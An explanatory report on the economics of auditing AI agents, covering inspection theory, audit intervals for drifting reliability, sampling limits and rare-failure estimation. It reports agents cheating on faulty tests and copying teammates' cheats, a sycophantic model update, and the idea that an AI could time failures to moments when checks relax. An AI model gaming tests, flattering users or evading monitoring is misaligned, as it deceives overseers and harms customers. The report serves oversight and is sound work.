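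On a typical day, about 1.5% of the entries changed. Only 11.9% changed at least once within 30 days, compared with the 36% expected if changes had fallen on servers at random, because the same servers kept changing. Three-quarters of the servers never changed, while the 5% that changed most often produced 61% of the changes. The average daily rate is therefore a poor guide to how long an audit of any particular tool will stay valid. The risk is higher for an agent that uses several tools: with ten servers picked at random, and changes independent of one another, the chance that at least one entry changes within a month is about 72%.

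Re-checking only the servers that changed most in the past saves money, but it missed most changes when Bharti tested it with a budget that covered 5% of servers. It caught about 27% of the known servers that later changed, and only about 20% of those whose description changed. It also missed every newly listed server, and these made up about half of all the servers that changed. Bharti recommends re-checking a description whenever its text changes, which came to about 39 checks a day, and periodically checking the entire registry. Doing the full check monthly would add about 630 checks a day.

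Automatic checks can themselves be out of date. Bharti runs a program that screens these descriptions, and 4% of its 18,543 stored verdicts referred to text that the registry no longer published. About half of those were wrong from the start because the program had been reading an old copy of the registry.

These numbers cover only the registry's text. A server's owner can change what its tools do without editing the entry, and the study did not measure how often that happens.

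### Sudden steps and gradual drift

The production failures above all began as sudden steps, but the companies took very different amounts of time to correct them.

| Company | Change | Introduced | Fix or rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sycophantic update | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
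| Anthropic | Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Anthropic | Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The two slowest corrections involved a fault that at first affected very few requests and a loss of quality that the company had accepted on purpose. For an agent that handles a million requests a month, a sudden rise in the defect rate from 1% to 2% causes about 1,300 extra faulty results in four days and 10,000 in a month. A company that relied on quarterly audits would take 45 days on average to notice the rise, even if the audits never missed one. Monitoring live traffic, or running an extra audit whenever something changes, is therefore better for catching sudden rises, though the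 extra audit works only for changes that the company knows about.

Gradual drift is harder to see from one week to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, though still too rarely to worry anyone. It became more frequent with later models, but no drop in a test score had pointed to the problem, and staff found the cause a few months later. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, they had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of answers but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin". The metaphors had also spread to answers without the personality, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

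A more serious fault could grow in the same way. If a defect rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, an alarm that compares this week with last week will probably never go off. Two audits of 3,000 conversations a month apart can't reliably detect the rise either, but two audits a year apart can, because the rate will have risen by 1.2 points. The comparison only works if the auditors apply the same standards both times. Facchini could rule out changed questions as the reason for GPT-4.1's new preferences because the 2025 and 2026 prompt files were identical.

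Slow drift is a good reason to keep periodic audits even when a monitor is running. Rerunning old test cases shows whether the agent has changed, and checking fresh samples shows whether customers are getting worse results.

### Why AI defects come in clusters

Copies of an AI model all change together, whereas two machines in a factory usually wear out at different times. When OpenAI released the sycophantic update, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that they shared a single default personality. Anthropic's routing bug affected some people repeatedly, because the follow-up to a misrouted request was likely to go to the same wrong server.

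When failures cluster in time, an average defect rate is less informative. If an agent handles a million requests a month with a 1% defect rate and its failures are independent, it will produce 10,000 failures every month, give or take 200. The average is also 1% if the rate is 0.5% in nine months out of ten and 5.5% in the tenth, but the agent then produces 5,000 failures in most months and 55,000 in a bad one. An audit in a good month would put the rate at half its long-run average, and grading more conversations from that month would make the auditors more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

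Agents that see each other's work can also pick up each other's faults. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating, and cheating was against its instructions. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was broken.

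In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could read a record of their teammates' work, 4% cheated if the record contained only honest solutions, and 94% cheated if it contained a cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours and one agent was instructed to cheat, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Warnings from honest agents limited the share to 12%.

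The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a broken test, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such outbreaks happen in ordinary use. Customer service agents that handle separate conversations have no obvious way to copy one another. They might copy one another if each could look up the refunds that others had approved.

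All this undermines the factory model's assumption that stages fail independently. Consider a task with ten steps, each of which goes wrong 1% of the time. The model's formula gives a 9.6% chance of at least one error. If the errors always occur together, only 1% of tasks are affected, but those tasks are wrong at every step. If the errors never coincide, 10% of tasks are affected. A company that knows only the error rate per step can't tell whether 1% or 10% of its customers get a faulty result, so it has to measure whole tasks. Checks can also fail together. Two checks that each catch 80% of defects will together miss 4% of defects if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones.

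The experiments also contradict a simpler assumption, that a bad unit has no effect on the next one once it is removed. In one experiment, Vaid's AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so its effectiveness by the factory's measure was above 0.99. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that saw one went on to cheat. If the reviewer caught those cheats at the same rate, only about 0.2% of all the work would be undetected cheats. Customers would be well protected, but the company would still have to redo a third of the work. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record would probably avoid much of this rework, since agents that saw only honest work rarely cheated.

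## How much to check and how often

If a company knows its defect rate and knows that the rate will not change, its cheapest policy is to check all of its output or none of it, rather than a sample. Sampling starts to save money when the rate changes, and the company then also has to decide how often to check.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, gave a rule for checking incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) traces it to his book *Out of the Crisis*. A factory divides the cost of checking one part by the cost of letting a faulty one through. It should check every part if the defect rate is above this ratio and none if the rate is below it.

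A check costs the same whether the part is sound or faulty. Skipping the check costs money only if the part is faulty, so the average cost of skipping it is the defect rate, d, times the cost of an escaped defect. In the factory example, a check cost 10 cents and an escaped defect cost $20, so the break-even defect rate is 0.5%. At a defect rate of 2%, skipping the check saves 10 cents but costs an average of 40 cents.

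Checking only some of the parts can't save more than the better of checking all or checking none. If each check saves 30 cents on average, a factory that checks four parts in ten gets four-tenths of the possible saving. It learns nothing useful about the other six, because it already knows the defect rate and one faulty part doesn't make the next more likely to be faulty.

The rule needs two adjustments in practice. A defect that the inspector catches still costs something to repair or replace, so Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, subtracts that amount from the cost of an escape. Checks also miss some defects, which reduces their benefit in proportion to their effectiveness, e. Checking then pays if

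d > cost of a check / [e × (cost of an escape − cost of fixing a caught defect)].

With an effectiveness of 0.8 and $1 to replace a caught part, the break-even rate in the example rises from 0.5% to about 0.66%.

The cost of an escape is hard to estimate because, as Michel Baudin notes on his blog (2017), most of it is damage to the company's reputation. For an AI agent, this uncertainty can reverse the decision about whether to check. In the earlier example of rare but very expensive failures, the average escape cost about $51 if one defect in 1,000 was the expensive kind, and about $6 if one in 10,000 was. If a check costs 1 cent and catches every defect, the break-even defect rate is 0.02% in the first case and 0.17% in the second. A company whose agent fails 0.1% of the time should therefore check everything if the first frequency is right and nothing if the second is.

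Deming also assumed that control charts monitor production continuously and that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector. Papadakis, who applied the rule to several manufacturing cases, calls this assumption critical. In these cases the rule agreed with what the factories did, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but several of them still had not done so after a long time.

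### What a sample is worth

According to Hryniewicz, sampling a continuous process can be the cheapest policy only if the quality of the process varies around the break-even rate.

Suppose an agent handles a million requests a month, a check costs 10 cents, and a missed defect costs $10, so checking breaks even at a defect rate of 1%. Suppose also that the check catches every defect and that fixing one costs nothing. The defect rate is 0.5% in nine months out of ten and 5.5% in the tenth. Checking everything costs $100,000 a month. Checking nothing costs the same on average, but the cost is $50,000 in a good month and $550,000 in a bad one.

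If a company knew at the start of each month whether the month would be bad, it would turn the checks on only in bad months, and its average cost would fall to $55,000. That knowledge is therefore worth up to $45,000 a month. If the two rates were 0.2% and 0.8% instead, the knowledge would be worth nothing, because the company would leave the checks off in both kinds of month.

Paying for an audit is a way to get this knowledge. *An economic comparison of inspection and control charting using simulation* (Tannock, 1997) found that periodic sampling had an economic advantage over other strategies, such as checking every unit, where production suffered from identifiable disturbances. This fits the same logic, since a disturbance is something sampling can detect.

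### Dodge's switching plan

Companies can switch between checking every unit and checking a sample, depending on what the inspector finds. The statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for doing this in 1943, and the 1958 paper *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* describes how it works. The inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row, i, are sound, then checks only a fraction f of the units. As soon as one of those is faulty, the inspector goes back to checking every unit until another i in a row are sound.

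If the defect rate is constant, the share of units that the inspector checks in the long run is

f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − d)ⁱ].

One example is a plan with i = 100 and f = 5%, in which the inspector catches every defect in the units checked and replaces each defective unit with a sound one.

| Defect rate before checks | Share of units checked | Defect rate after checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
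| 1% | 13% | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.50% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.51% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 0.005% |

The customer gets the worst quality when the defect rate is moderate. When the rate is very high, the inspector almost never sees 100 sound units in a row and so keeps checking everything. Even without knowing the defect rate, the factory can rely on no more than about 1.5% of the units it ships being faulty.

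The limit of 1.5% holds only if d stays constant. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit if d changes, but a higher one. Hryniewicz gives the formula as (1 − f)/(1 + if), which is about 16% in this example. The process would reach that limit only if it turned bad exactly when the inspector relaxed the checks. A machine can't time its defects this way, but a supplier or an AI system that notices when the checks relax might come closer.

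The plan handles an ordinary jump in the defect rate much better. If the rate rises while the inspector is sampling one unit in 20, about 19 faulty units get through before the inspector finds one, whatever the new rate is. At a 2% defect rate, finding one takes 1,000 units on average. An agent that gets a million requests a month handles that many in about 45 minutes, so a company that graded a random 5% of replies as they went out would notice the jump long before a quarterly audit would.

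The plan is hard to apply to AI. Human reviewers can't easily go from checking 5% of replies to checking all of them within the hour. Even in factories, Hryniewicz says, frequent switching caused serious organisational problems, and later versions of the plan allow an isolated defect without a return to full checking. An automated check is easier to switch on, but it misses some defects, so the plan's guaranteed limit no longer holds. If 20% of replies are faulty and a check that catches 80% of faults examines every reply, 4% of customers still get a faulty one. A 1988 US military standard limited how long full checking could go on when production stayed bad. Once that time ran out, inspection stopped until somebody had taken corrective action.

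### How hard to look

The analysis so far has assumed that a check has a fixed cost and a fixed effectiveness. But a person reviewing an AI's draft can spend two minutes on it or twenty. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how much time is worth spending.

In Lijo's model, a faulty draft has one defect that matters, which takes a reviewer five minutes on average to find. Fixing it takes ten minutes, but if the reviewer misses it, somebody loses 600 minutes later, so a catch saves 590. If the defect is still there, each extra minute of review has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding it. An extra minute therefore saves, on average, about 590/5, or 118, minutes multiplied by the chance that the draft has an undiscovered defect. It is worth spending as long as that chance is above 1/118, or about 0.85%.

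Before review, the chance that a draft has an undiscovered defect is the AI's defect rate, d. If d is below 0.85%, the reviewer should send the draft out unread. If d is higher, the reviewer should keep checking until the chance of an undiscovered defect falls to 0.85%, which takes 5 × ln(d/0.85%) minutes.

| AI's defect rate | Minutes of checking | Share of defects caught | Drafts sent out with a defect |
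|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

When the AI's defect rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer saves more than 11 minutes a draft, but the customer gets exactly as many defects as before. The customer gets fewer defects only when the AI's defect rate falls below 0.85% or when defects become easier to find. If the average search took half as long, that threshold would halve to 0.42%.

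This result depends on the reviewer adjusting to the AI. An automated monitor catches a fixed share of defects, say 80%, so if the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes, a tenth as many escape. The exact equality also depends on how the reviewer searches. In a variant where the reviewer stops at the first defect found, the escape rate is 0.84% when the AI gets 2% of drafts wrong and 0.60% when it gets 30% wrong, so slightly more defects escape when the AI is better.

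Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewer knew the true defect rate, it jumped from checking nothing to checking everything as the rate rose, close to the break-even point implied by the costs in its instructions. This looks more like Deming's rule than Lijo's gradual one. When Lijo told the reviewer that the defect rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment used a single model with explicit costs, so it is only weak evidence about human reviewers.

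Overestimating the AI's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it by the same factor. In the model, a reviewer who overestimates it tenfold appears to save about 12 minutes a draft but actually loses about 33, because more defects escape. A reviewer who underestimates it tenfold loses only 7. These figures apply when the defect rate is high enough that even the reviewer who overestimates reliability checks a little. A company that wants to stop checking altogether needs good evidence that the rate is below the threshold. With Lijo's numbers, that means 352 audited drafts with no defects.

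### The cost of waiting between audits

Factories often check production with a control chart. An inspector plots a measurement from each periodic sample and raises an alarm if it falls outside set limits. In 1956 Acheson Duncan worked out how to choose the sample size, the interval between samples and the limits to minimise total cost. Thomas Lorenzen and Lonnie Vance published a general version of his method in 1986.

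These models usually assume that the process works well until it suddenly jumps to a worse state and stays there until somebody notices. If the jump is equally likely at any time between two samples, it goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. A longer interval reduces the cost of sampling but increases the damage from each jump.

Suppose an agent has one such jump a year on average. Each jump costs the company $10,000 a week until it is found and fixed, and an audit costs $3,000. With an audit every h weeks, audits cost 3,000/h a week on average, and undetected jumps cost (10,000/52) × h/2. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, at about 5.6 weeks. If each audit had a 50% chance of detecting the jump, the average time to detection would rise from half an interval to one and a half, and the best interval would fall to about 3.2 weeks.

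A higher false alarm rate makes it better to check less often. *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval* (Deeb and Hryniewicz, 2004) gives an example in which a sample costs a tenth as much as investigating a false alarm, and a repair gains 50 times as much as that investigation costs. If the process goes out of control once a year, and false alarms and misses each have a probability of 1%, the best interval is about 3.3 weeks. Raising the false alarm rate to 5% lengthens it to 3.9 weeks, while raising the miss rate to 10% shortens it to 3.1 weeks.

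In *A Quality-Cost Model of In-line inspections for excursion detection and reduction*, Hall, Young and colleagues applied the same economics in a chip factory that had to divide a fixed number of inspections among many production steps. The best number for each step is proportional to the square root of its risk, which is how often the step goes wrong multiplied by what that costs. A step with 100 times the risk therefore gets ten times the inspections. They report that the method worked well in the factory, but not how much money it saved. A company with several AI agents and one audit team could divide the team's time in the same way.

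The literature on optimising control charts is large but seldom applied. According to *A unified approach to the economic aspects of statistical quality control*, few practitioners have tried to optimise their charts, partly because the cost models are too complex.

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, study where to place a limited number of human reviews within one long AI task. They show that the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the work goes on. Early reviews correct the AI's idea of what the person wants, and later ones take more effort because there is more to read. Tests in which AI agents wrote literature reviews and built websites supported this result. The result doesn't carry over to audits of a running service, where there is no reason for each audit to take more work than the last.

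### An interval for gradual drift

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) derives an audit interval for an agent whose reliability drifts instead of jumping. The paper models reliability as a number that moves up or down at random, where q is the variance of one week's movement. An audit gives the company a fresh estimate of this number. The estimate then becomes less certain, with its variance growing by q every week.

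Acting on a wrong estimate costs money, because the company repairs the wrong thing or leaves a fault alone. Zhang and Esposito assume that this loss rises with the square of the error. The loss weight, κ (kappa), is the weekly loss per unit of squared error. Over an interval of h weeks, drift adds an average of qh/2 to the variance, which costs κqh/2 a week. If an audit costs c, the company also pays c/h a week for audits. The sum of the two is lowest at

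h* = √(2c/(κq)).

The company should audit more often if the agent drifts faster or mistakes cost more, and less often if audits are expensive. Continuous evaluation is optimal only in the limit where audits are free or drift is infinitely fast. Otherwise, the formula gives a definite interval between audits, if someone has measured q.

### Measuring drift in an interviewing agent

Zhang and Esposito measured q for Zara, a voice and video agent that interviews job applicants for the recruitment firm micro1. Zara held roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. From March to August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recordings in 14 batches roughly two weeks apart. They scored nine aspects of each interview, such as delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation, and the researchers combined these scores into one index.

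The scores depended heavily on who gave them. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the index. The stricter one joined in late May, while the agent was improving. The stricter scoring offset the improvement, so the raw average hardly moved over the five months. After adjusting for which reviewer scored each batch, Zhang and Esposito found that reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations.

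The correction was possible only because one reviewer had scored part of every batch. A single adjustment for strictness would not have been enough, because the reviewer who gave lower scores on the index also flagged fewer critical failures. A company that upgrades its AI judge between two audits has the same problem and can solve it by having both versions grade some of the same conversations.

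The company logged three updates that affected the live agent's behaviour, but these accounted for little of the movement. The standard deviation of weekly movement was 0.075 when Zhang and Esposito included the periods around the updates, and 0.086 when they left them out. The largest shift, of 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the most recent update. An unlogged change of settings, a change by the model's supplier or a different mix of applicants could have caused it, but the cause can't be identified from the data.

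At this rate of drift, an evaluation goes stale after about five weeks, meaning the company can no longer tell whether the agent has changed by 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the biggest shift around any of its updates. But the 95% interval is 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches give only an imprecise estimate of q. The estimate also depends heavily on the shift in late May. Without it, the remaining movement between updates was consistent with no drift.

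Using q = 0.086², or about 0.0074, the formula gives an audit interval. The reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month, which comes to a little over $3,000 a batch, so c = $3,000 is a reasonable assumption. The loss weight is a guess, because Zhang and Esposito had no data on it. At κ = $20,000 a week, misjudging the agent by 0.2 standard deviations costs $800 a week. The best interval is then

√(2 × 3,000 / (20,000 × 0.0074)) ≈ 6.4 weeks.

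The company doesn't need to hit this number exactly. Audits and drift together cost about $940 a week at the best audit interval, $1,020 with monthly audits and $1,190 with quarterly ones. The uncertainty about q matters more, because the best audit interval ranges from about 3 to 13 weeks across the 95% interval for the weekly movement.

Higher stakes shorten the interval less than proportionally. If κ is 100 times as large, the interval falls to a tenth, or about four and a half days. The closed form is rough at so short an interval because it ignores the audit's sampling error, which is small compared with six weeks of drift but about as large as the drift over four or five days. With batches of about 190 interviews, as in the study, the full formula gives just under four days. But the reviewers typically took about a week to score an interview, so the company would start its next audit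 before it had the results of the last one.

### No repair, no return

Zhang and Esposito also prove that an evaluation is worth nothing if it cannot lead to a repair. If the company has no engineers to spare, or will make the same changes whatever the audit finds, it pays for the audit without reducing its losses from failures.

An audit can be worth less to a company that can make more repairs. In one example, an agent has two possible faults, only one of which is real. The real fault costs 10 if left in place, and each repair costs 1. A company that can make both repairs will remove the real fault anyway, so an audit saves it only the 1 it would have spent on the unnecessary repair. Without an audit, a company that can make only one repair would have to guess which fault is real, so the audit is worth 5 to it. If a company can make no repairs, the audit is worth nothing.

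At micro1, evaluation produced findings about every two weeks, but the live agent changed only three times in five months. No entry in the change log cited an evaluation finding. This suggests that the bottleneck was fixing problems rather than finding them, although a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. In May and June, scores for a test version of the agent fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 2.9. The fault never reached applicants, but the records don't show whether the evaluation or the engineers' own testing stopped it.

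There is no estimate of the programme's effect because the company evaluated the whole deployment, leaving no unevaluated part for comparison. Support tickets about interviews did fall by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which is consistent with the scores. Assuming each complaint costs the company $100, the programme saved enough in September to cover the reviewers' pay if it caused at least 18% of that month's estimated reduction in complaints. The average reduction over the summer, though, was much smaller than September's.

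### Audits after a change

The formula for drift assumes that the agent moves a little every week, but Zara's index moved in a few steps, like most of the production failures described earlier. More frequent audits would catch such steps sooner, but they waste money in weeks when nothing happens. An extra audit after a known change is worth its cost only if changes go wrong often enough.

With audits every 6.4 weeks, an update waits an average of 3.2 weeks to be checked. If a bad update costs $10,000 a week until somebody notices it, and one update in five is bad, an immediate audit costs $3,000 and saves an average of $6,400. If only one in 20 is bad, the average saving is $1,600, so the company should wait for the next scheduled audit unless the update is unusually risky. A company that releases changes every day can't afford a full audit of each one, so it has to pick the changes most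 likely to do damage, such as a new underlying model or a rewritten set of instructions.

Audits after known changes can't replace regular audits, because the largest shift in Zara's index came without an update. Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend an evaluation after every update, and basing the interval between regular audits on the movement that logged changes don't explain. Keeping the dates of regular audits unpredictable is a separate precaution, meant to stop people from preparing for them.

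The audit also has to be quick. If the results take a week, an agent that handles a million requests a month will process more than 230,000 before they arrive. Testing the update before release avoids this delay, but only for faults that the tests can detect. OpenAI's sycophantic update had passed its tests.

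## What a periodic audit costs and what it can detect

Most of the audit intervals so far are based on a cost of $3,000 per audit. Published figures range from less than a dollar for an automated test to several million dollars a year for continuous scrutiny of an AI developer. Even a cheap audit can find common failures. But an audit that grades a few thousand random cases will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, and failures that rare can still be the most expensive.

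### One audit from start to finish

Auditors first choose their cases. They can draw a random sample of past conversations for almost nothing, but test cases with known right answers are expensive to build. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked people who build tasks for AI agents about prices, and most quoted $200 to $2,000 a task. An agent that works on websites also needs a copy of the site, so that it can't touch real accounts. Barber and Denain report that a simple copy costs about $20,000 and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Most buyers want these tasks for training models, so the prices are only a rough guide to the cost of an audit.

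Next, the auditors run the agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports median model fees of roughly $800 for testing one agent on eight benchmarks.

Costs vary widely around these averages. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one run of an airline customer service test costs between $0.31 and $180, depending on the model, the software around it and how much text it may produce. Reported costs are also unreliable. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that the costs on a public leaderboard differed from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7.

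One run per case may not be enough, because an agent's results vary between runs. Hugging Face cites a customer service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. If every attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would succeed eight times in a row less than 2% of the time. The failures must therefore cluster in certain tasks, so eight runs of one case are less informative than single runs of eight different cases. Running every case eight times would also raise the $40,000 bill to $320,000.

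Grading the results adds to the cost of an audit. PaperBench, a test in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $8,000 in model fees to run and $1,320 to grade with a cheap AI judge. A stronger judge would cost about $16,600, twice as much as running the agent. Human graders can cost even more. The reviewers who scored the interviewing agent Zara cost about $16 a recording. At that rate, grading 3,000 conversations would cost $48,000, though a text chat takes less time to grade than a video interview.

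Finally, analysts estimate the failure rate and its margin of error, correct for differences in strictness between graders, and look for common causes. They report to someone who can order a repair. This work takes expert time, but not much more for 3,000 cases than for 300.

Suppose a company builds 200 test cases at $1,000 each and runs each of them eight times at $1.84 a run. The cases cost $200,000 and the runs just under $3,000. Once the cases are built, the next audit costs only the runs, the grading and the analysis, so the company should leave out the $200,000 when it calculates how often to audit. An audit of past conversations costs little to set up, but most of its cost recurs because the company pays for grading every time.

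### What a clean result proves

If a share d of an agent's tasks fail and auditors grade n tasks chosen at random, their chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

| Defect rate | Chance of seeing a failure in 3,000 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance | Failures a day at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 26% | 30,000 | 100 |
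| 0.001% | 3% | 300,000 | 10 |

An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks has a 97% chance of getting through a 3,000-case audit without a failure. If it handles a million tasks a day, it fails an average of ten times a day. If each failure costs $50,000, as in the earlier example of the runaway accounting agent, the average loss is 50 cents a task. A 10-cent check on every task would pay for itself if it caught more than a fifth of these failures, but the company couldn't learn from the audit results that the check was worth buying.

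Auditors who find no failures in n cases can use the formula to set an upper limit on d. If d were above 3/n, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time, so they can say with 95% confidence that d is below about 3/n. For 3,000 clean cases, the limit is 0.1%. For the 190 or so recordings that $3,000 paid for in Zara's case, it is 1.6%. In Lijo's model, a reviewer needed 352 clean drafts before it was safe to stop checking, which follows from the same rule.

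Showing that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks would take reviewing 300,000 cases without finding a failure, which would cost $4.8 million at the price of Zara's reviewers. Measuring a rate that low with a relative error of 10% would take about 10 million runs, according to *SCARCE* (2026).

The rule assumes that the cases are a random sample of the agent's real work, which a set of hand-written tests is not. It also assumes that the graders make no mistakes. If the agent's true failure rate is one in 100,000, a sample of 3,000 cases will contain an average of 0.03 real failures, but graders who wrongly fail one sound case in 1,000 will report about three false ones. The evaluator METR, which measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, gives no figure for a 99% success rate. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that such a figure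 would require many more tasks and would be more distorted by broken ones.

When failures are common, a small number of audits is enough to find one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that staff at AI developers regularly explain work done largely by AI to independent auditors, to show that some responsible person understands it. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 44 audits if 10% of projects would fail, and 90 if 5% would.

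These numbers come from the formula above, which assumes that auditors pick projects at random and that failures are independent. Seventeen audits of the same team would reveal little about the rest of the company. Detecting a problem is also much easier than measuring how common it is. If four of the 17 projects failed, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%.

### Why an agent's confidence is harder to check

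Sending experts the replies that an AI judge judges with low confidence works well only if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence are right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a limit on how precisely anyone can measure this gap. Let m be the number of graded cases, ε the error rate, and L a limit on how sharply the gap can change between one confidence level and the next. No method that grades a random sample can guarantee an average error much below

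(Lε/m)^(1/3),

leaving aside constants and a logarithmic factor. Because of the cube root, halving this floor takes eight times as many cases. Halving the margin of error on a plain failure rate takes only four times as many. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, Wang calculates a floor of 0.6 percentage points for accuracy and 2.8 for calibration, at an error rate of 16%.

Rarer errors make the problem worse. A model that reports 99.9% confidence but is right only 99.8% of the time fails twice in 1,000 answers instead of once. Its correct answers don't reveal the difference, so the auditor has to wait for failures. With 14,000 cases and L = 1, the floor is about 1.9 percentage points when the error rate is 10%. When the error rate is 0.1%, the floor is about 0.4 points, which is four times the error rate.

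An auditor needs roughly 1/ε² graded cases to estimate calibration error to within ε, the model's error rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, that is about a million cases. Detecting a calibration error as large as ε takes only about 1/ε cases, or 1,000. An auditor who can choose which confidence levels to test, instead of relying on a random sample, can also estimate the calibration error with on the order of 1,000 cases.

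Wang also considers evaluation without correct answers to check against. A model could give the same answers with the same confidence in two worlds, even though its confidence is justified in only one. Any estimate of calibration error based on the model's output alone would be the same in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one. In the worst case it is off by at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second model acting as judge has the same problem if it sees only the questions and answers.

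Wang's conclusion that self-evaluation gives "exactly zero information" about calibration is too strong as a description of practice, because the proof covers only the worst case. In the paper's tests, models' confidence helped predict which answers were right, though it was a poor guide to the size of the calibration gap. An AI judge that can look up the customer's order or run the code also has the kind of evidence that the theorem assumes it lacks. But a company still can't validate an AI judge just by asking another one. Somebody has to compare a sample of the first judge's verdicts with answers known to be right.

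Wang's cube-root floor and 1/ε² requirement apply to calibration, as does Wang's result that the cost of verification can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a pipeline. None of these applies to an auditor who just counts failed tasks, so the arithmetic in the table holds for that auditor. The two-worlds argument still applies, because nobody can work out a failure rate without some evidence of which answers are wrong.

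### Ways around the sampling problem

Auditors can find rare failures with fewer cases if they know which tasks to test. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 tasks, but only on refunds for orders paid in two currencies, which make up 0.1% of its work. It then fails on 1% of those refunds, so testing 300 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Multiplying the failure rate on those refunds by their share of the agent's work gives the overall failure rate.

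Auditors would have difficulty guessing that two-currency refunds are the problem. They can instead search for any input that makes the agent fail, which is known as red teaming. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that red teaming finds failures without showing how often they would occur in ordinary use.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can deliberately make it fail more often, then correct for this when they estimate how often the original model fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, push a model's internal activity towards harmful answers and count the failures, giving each one a weight. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

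Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports that the method's estimate becomes unstable if the altered model hardly ever fails in some of the ways the real one does.

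*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses versions of a model from before and after safety training. In one example, the training was meant to stop a small model from writing code that could leak a password-like token. Typically, neither version failed in 2,000 runs, so ordinary sampling couldn't show whether the training had helped.

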